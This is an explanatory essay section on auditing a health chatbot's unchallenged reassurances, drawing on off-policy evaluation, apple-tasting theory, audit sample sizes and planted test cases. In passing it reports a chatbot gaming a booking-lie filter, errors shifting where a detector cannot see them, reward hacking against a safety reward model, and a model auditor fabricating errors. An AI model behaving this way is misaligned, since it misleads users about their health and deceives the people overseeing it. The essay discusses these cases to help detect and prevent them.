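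*Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) points out that the basic estimators all share this weakness because they assume every reward is recorded. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, prove that estimates remain unbiased if outcomes are missing at random, but can be biased otherwise. They add a second set of weights for the chance that an outcome is observed. In the example, each reported success would count twice and each reported failure ten times, which restores the 480 and the 320. The developer would have to know those two reporting rates, which is the same problem as with the 20% copy rate.

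*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes an attempt to handle both gaps in a real product. The researchers avoided enormous weights by evaluating only two choices in each reply: which tool the assistant used and what style it wrote in. They also modelled which replies users would rate. The pilot had only 23 sessions, and its corrected ratings still measured satisfaction.

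A shadow variable could replace the unknown reporting rates. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses what happens next as the shadow variable. In the paper's hospital data on sepsis, a patient's later condition carries information about how well an earlier treatment worked, even if nobody recorded the immediate result. The method requires that the later condition has no separate influence on whether the result was recorded. Hospitals keep measuring their patients, but a chatbot has this information only if the user comes back and describes their later condition.

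Operators have much more data on other user behaviour. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) uses such data as secondary rewards, which are available more often than the main reward, to make estimates less noisy. For a chatbot, the obvious candidates are copies, return visits and conversation length, but all three can be high when a user believes a false reassurance.

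## Checking unchallenged answers on purpose

To find out whether unquestioned reassurances were right, the developer has to audit some of them without waiting for a complaint. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem since 1992. Their results show how often a learner should check cases it believes are fine, and what can happen if it never does.

### Tasting apples that look fine

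Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, defined a problem in which a learner gets feedback on an item only if it accepts it. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, explain the name with a packaging plant where a worker looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. A tasted apple can't be sold, so tasting a good one wastes it. If the worker passes a bad apple, it goes to market and the worker never learns of the mistake. Tasting an apple corresponds to a chatbot's warning, and passing one to a reassurance.

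The method starts with an ordinary learning program, designed to receive the truth about every apple. Suppose that with full feedback it would pass at most M₋ bad apples and needlessly taste at most M₊ good ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate how Helmbold and colleagues adapt such a program to a run of T apples:

1. The program predicts whether the apple is bad.
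2. If it predicts "bad", the worker tastes the apple.
3. If it predicts "good", the worker still tastes the apple with probability √(M₋/T).
4. The program learns from every tasted apple and ignores the rest.

If some rule that the program can learn classifies every apple correctly, the expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The second term combines the losses from checking too much and too little. Let p be the chance of tasting an apple that the program would pass. The extra tastings waste at most pT good apples on average. When an extra tasting finds a bad apple, it corrects the program, which needs at most M₋ such corrections. On average, 1/p − 1 bad apples go to market before each correction. The table uses 10,000 apples and an M₋ of 4. It leaves out M₊, which is the same for every p.

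| Chance of tasting an apple the program would pass | Good apples wasted, at most | Bad apples sent to market, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,996 | 4,006 |
| 2% (the formula's value) | 200 | 196 | 396 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 36 | 1,036 |

If p is 0, the program could pass every bad apple and never receive a correction.

The formula treats both mistakes as equally bad. If sending a bad apple to market is 100 times as bad as wasting a good one, the best p in this example rises tenfold, to 20%. A chatbot that followed this rule would warn a fifth of the users it believed to be healthy, just to find out whether they were.

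### How the number of mistakes grows

With 100 times as many apples, the bound's second term grows only tenfold, so mistakes become a smaller share of the total. Raman and colleagues prove that, when some learnable rule is always right, the worst-case expected number of mistakes must either stay constant, grow like √T or grow like T. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow like T.

How fast mistakes grow depends on how many bad apples a learner with full feedback may have to pass to keep its needless tastings below a fixed limit. If it never has to pass one, the number of mistakes stays constant. If it has to pass some, but a fixed number is enough, mistakes grow like √T. If no fixed number is enough, they grow like T.

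For example, suppose there are unlimited varieties of apple and only one is bad. With full feedback, a learner can pass every apple until the first bad one appears, and it makes one mistake. Without feedback on passed apples, a learner using this strategy may never identify the bad variety, and even the best strategy's mistakes grow as √T. If instead only one variety is good, the learner can taste every apple until it finds a good one and then pass that variety, so it again makes only one mistake. The missing feedback therefore matters when bad cases are rare, as they usually are among reassurances.

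Real labels are noisy, so there may be no rule that is right every time. Raman and colleagues show that even then, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly like √T. Their algorithm for this case keeps the probability of tasting above a fixed minimum and uses inverse probability weighting, dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it.

Nearly all of these methods choose randomly. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable method that doesn't, and proved that a deterministic learner can learn any set of rules that a randomized one can. Its mistake bound is only slightly larger, growing like √(T log T) instead of √T, although the gap is wider when labels are noisy.

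Raman and colleagues had already found a simple deterministic solution to the problem with one bad variety. The learner counts how often it has passed each variety and tastes an apple of that variety when the count reaches √T, which is 100 when there are T = 10,000 apples. At most 100 varieties can reach that count, so the learner wastes at most about 100 good apples and passes at most 100 bad ones. But this fixed rule is less useful for estimating an error rate, because many apples have no chance of being tasted and inverse probability weighting can't represent them.

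An operator with a log of past answers can also choose which to look at first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that choose their own order, like a company deciding which job applicants to interview. It finds that when some rule is right about all n items, the number of mistakes either stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly like √n, or grows like n.

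Choosing the order doesn't help much with the single bad variety, because we learn nothing about the other varieties from a good result for one. The rate is still about √n. Suppose there are 100 varieties with 100 apples each, and at most one variety is bad. Tasting one apple of each wastes about 100 good apples, and tasting none may send 100 bad ones to market.

### What one program learned without extra checks

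*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes Helmbold and colleagues' method with a checking probability that falls over time. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) used a version of this method to train language software with fewer expert labels. Their program, LEAQI, labels text one word at a time, for instance by marking the names of people and organisations. When its confidence is low, it can get the label from an expert or from a simple heuristic, such as a lookup in a list of names.

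A second model, the difference classifier, predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic. If it predicts disagreement, LEAQI queries the expert and gets the correct label. If it wrongly predicts agreement, LEAQI trains on the heuristic's wrong label and the error goes undetected.

To prevent this, LEAQI sometimes asks the expert anyway, with probability

√((m + 1)/t)

Here t is the number of checks so far and m is the number of mistakes they have revealed. After 100 checks with three mistakes, the probability is 20%. After 2,500 checks it is 4% if there are still only three mistakes, but 10% if there are 24. The rate of checking therefore falls only while the checks reveal few mistakes.

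Brantley and colleagues compared LEAQI with and without these checks on three tasks, using a simulated expert. On two of them, finding names and finding key phrases, the version without checks learned faster but ended up substantially less accurate. On the third, labelling Greek parts of speech, the checks made little difference. A developer who ran only a short trial of the first two tasks would have seen better results from the version that later did worse.

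Even with these checks, LEAQI never quite matched a program that asked the expert whenever it was unsure on the task of finding names. Brantley and colleagues think the difference classifier became too confident too quickly, especially about the label "not a name". Most words are not names, so the heuristic is usually right when it gives this label, and the few exceptions are easy to miss. The researchers had already given each label its own checking rate and raised the rate for common labels. A chatbot developer could likewise track reassurances about chest pain separately from those about a sore throat, so that many easy cases don't lower the checking rate for dangerous ones.

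### From tasting to auditing

In apple tasting, the learner has to change its decision to find out the true label. An audit removes that need. The chatbot gives the answer it rates highest and an expert later checks a sample, so no user needs to receive a worse answer. Grant and Leslie describe the formal counterpart, selective sampling, in which the learner must decide every case and can pay separately for the true label.

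An audit takes reviewers' time and reduces users' privacy. If a doctor needs five minutes per conversation, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. The doctor also reads about symptoms that users may have told nobody else about. Removing names helps, but the doctor often needs the user's age, history and medicines to judge the answer, and these could identify the user. If users can refuse, the audit covers only those who agreed, and those who refused may have had different problems.

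An audit can also be less conclusive than tasting an apple. A bite shows whether the apple was bad, but a doctor who reads a conversation may not be able to tell whether the patient was ill. Checking what happened to the patient can settle some of these cases, but it takes longer.

### How many answers to check

Suppose experts check 3,000 reassurances chosen at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if n checks find no errors and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

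| Errors found | Checks | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.21% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit hardly depends on how many answers the chatbot gives, as long as the sample is a small part of them. But the harm grows with the number of answers, and a rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly 10,000 false reassurances in 10 million.

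These limits assume that experts recognise every error. If they recognise only half, 3,000 clean checks put the rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Rejecting correct reassurances can distort the estimate even more. If experts do this 1% of the time and the true error rate is 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 will report about 30 false errors and at most three real ones. A second expert should therefore confirm each reported error before anyone counts it.

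### Aiming the checks where errors are likely

Random checks find few errors when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 reassurances, of which 100 are false. A random sample of 1,000 will contain one false reassurance on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Suppose the developer has a detector that flags 5,000 of the reassurances, including 80 of the 100 false ones. Experts check 500 randomly chosen flagged answers and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones. On average, they would find eight errors among the flagged answers and about 0.1 among the unflagged ones.

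The error rate in this sample is much higher than in the full set of answers, but weighting corrects for this. Each flagged answer had a 500 in 5,000 chance of being checked, so each one checked counts as 10. Each unflagged answer had a 500 in 95,000 chance, so each one checked counts as 190. On average, the flagged group contributes 8 × 10 = 80 errors and the unflagged group contributes 0.105 × 190 ≈ 20, which gives the true total of 100.

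| How experts spend 1,000 checks | Errors found, on average | Estimated total, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 8.1 | 100 | 67 |
| 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 4.9 | 100 | 63 |
| 1,000 flagged | 16 | 80 | 18 |

The method in the last row finds the most errors and gives the steadiest estimate, but that estimate is too low because it leaves out the 20 errors the detector missed. The method in the second row finds more errors than the one in the third but estimates their number slightly less well. A developer who mainly wants training examples should check more flagged answers.

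Even the mixed designs provide little information about the unflagged group in a single round. With 500 checks, there is a 90% chance of finding no error in that group, and finding one adds 190 to the estimate. If the developer repeated the 500 checks every week and nothing else changed, they would find about five or six such errors in a year.

Unflagged answers still need to be checked, because training can shift errors into answers the detector doesn't flag. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot on the errors found, and false reassurances fall from 80 to 10 in the flagged group but rise from 20 to 200 in the unflagged group. An audit of flagged answers alone would show a drop of nearly 90%, even though the total had risen from 100 to 210. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their filter removed lies about bookings and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.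 After such a change, 500 checks of unflagged answers would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and 3,000 would find about six.

Targeting also depends on a good way to detect which answers are worth checking. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared choosing answers for expert feedback at random with choosing those where a reward model's grades varied most, or those where the reward model and the expert disagreed most. Neither kind of targeting improved the reward model more than random choice did. The tasks were writing stories and research plans, where a reward model can learn something from feedback on almost any answer, so the result may not apply to rare errors.

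### Whether a language model can do the checking

A language model could read all 100,000 answers, but it may miss the same errors as the chatbot, as in self-learning. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this indirectly. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and collected 1,000 faulty answers from real conversations. A model then revised each answer with feedback describing the problem and, separately, without it.

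For cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The table shows how often it chose the one that fixed the problem.

| Model that revised the answers | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 80.9% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so guessing would not score 50%. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because another model decided which revisions had fixed the problem. In those conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

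The judge could recognise the errors when nothing else differed. It preferred an original answer to a copy containing only the planted error more than 96% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that changes of style distracted the judge. An auditor of real answers has no correct original for comparison, so the lower figures are probably a better guide.

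Judges also did worse on problems they couldn't solve without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the planted error without feedback, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. On Qwen3-8B's cases, Qwen3-8B itself chose correctly 67.6% of the time, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 81% of the time. An auditing model should therefore be stronger than the chatbot or have information that the chatbot lacks. When no user has challenged an answer, that information could be a clinical guideline.

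Model auditors can also report errors that don't exist. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted misspellings, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 errors in single documents and 18 of 30 in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in six large batches. In the large batches, it also invented absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them.

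Parekh and colleagues conclude that auditors need small batches, but their evidence is weak. The large batches had eight documents each, and the model found 15 of 21 errors in a small batch of seven. One extra document is unlikely to explain why it did so much worse on the large batches. The model had to fetch every document from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to open some of them. If so, the results suggest that a model can write a convincing audit of documents it hasn't read.

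Their other remedy, which is more widely useful, is to have software check whether each passage an auditor quotes appears in the document. This would have exposed the squirrel. For a chatbot, the auditor could quote the sentence it considers unsafe. The check wouldn't catch a bad judgment about a real sentence. It also doesn't work for omissions, like the missing stroke warning for the man with double vision, because there is no sentence to quote.

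A model can help find errors even when most of its flags are wrong. In the earlier example, 80 of the 5,000 flagged answers were false, so more than 98% of the flags were wrong. The flags would be useless as final verdicts, but using them to guide expert checks raised the number of errors found from one to eight. The experts' checks of unflagged answers also measure what the model misses.

### Testing the auditors with planted cases

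Experts also miss errors, as the programmers did in Wen and colleagues' study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people compare some of the revised answers and found the task extremely difficult, because the answers were long and covered many specialities. A developer can measure how much an auditor misses by mixing cases with known answers into the audit.

Suppose doctors unknowingly review 60 planted false reassurances along with the real ones and catch 45. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. If the uncorrected estimate from their audit is 75 real errors, the corrected estimate is 75/0.75 = 100. The developer should also plant correct reassurances to measure how often doctors reject good answers.

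The correction works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Deliberate errors can be too obvious, and some turn out not to be errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of their altered answers by hand and found that 92% of the answers to technical questions were wrong, but only 59% of the answers to creative writing requests were. Errors found through earlier audits or patient follow-up are more realistic, but those from audits may still be easier to spot than the errors the audits missed.

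Planted cases let a developer compare doctors and models on the same answers without exposing more private conversations. But someone still has to check real answers to find out how often the chatbot makes such errors in use.

### Using the results in training

The most direct approach is to train the reward model on the experts' verdicts, each weighted by the number of answers it represents. In the design with 500 checks in each group, each verdict on a flagged answer counts 10 times and each verdict on an unflagged answer counts 190 times. The weighted verdicts represent all 100,000 reassurances, so the developer should not also count users' silence or approval as evidence that they were right.

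Large weights make this unstable. One error from the unflagged group would count more than twice as much as all eight from the flagged group combined, and the reward model might learn to penalise that error's wording. If the reward model learns from comparisons, each error must also be paired with a better answer. An expert can write one, such as a clear warning that fits the patient's symptoms, and mark it as preferred.

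Alternatively, the developer can leave the reward model for user preferences unchanged and subtract a penalty for the estimated chance that a reassurance is false. Suppose the reward model scores a reassurance one point higher than a warning. If the penalty is 100 times the probability of error, the warning has the higher total score whenever that probability is above 1%. If the penalty is 20 times the probability, the threshold is 5%. The developer can therefore set the threshold openly, based on how much harm each kind of error does, and users' preferences can still influence tone and clarity.

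A model trained on audit verdicts has to estimate that probability, and the chatbot may learn to write false reassurances that the model rates as safe. Ye and Benton studied this general problem by training language models against a learned reward model, which they repeatedly updated with expert feedback on the latest answers. A stronger language model served as the expert. In their story-writing task, this method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than having the expert judge every answer.

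A reward model trained only on the expert's scores began giving the chatbot misleading rewards within 200 training steps after every update, while reward models trained on the expert's written reasoning were much more reliable. Auditors should therefore record why a reassurance is unsafe, not just mark it as wrong.

These sample sizes are less encouraging for rare errors. Even the lightest version of this training used 3,000 expert judgments at the start and 1,500 more in each round, and every judgment was informative because it graded the quality of a story. If one reassurance in 1,000 is false, an audit of 3,000 random reassurances might contain only three errors. In some experiments, Ye and Benton also used about 100 expert judgments at a time to decide when to stop training. That many can reveal a fall in average quality, but at the same error rate, 100 checks have only about a 10% chance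 of including a false reassurance.

The developer can also keep audit results out of training and use them to decide whether to release a new model. Suppose a model passes if experts find no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen reassurances. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing, but a much better model, with a rate of 0.02%, has only a 55% chance. If the developer instead requires at most two errors in 6,300 reassurances, the first model's chance stays at 5% and the second's rises to 87%.

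A release test should include warnings as well as reassurances, or a model could pass by telling everyone to see a doctor. The developer should also randomly assign answers to training or testing before anyone reads them. After adjusting a model that failed, the developer needs a fresh sample for the next test, as with the language models that rewrote their own instructions.
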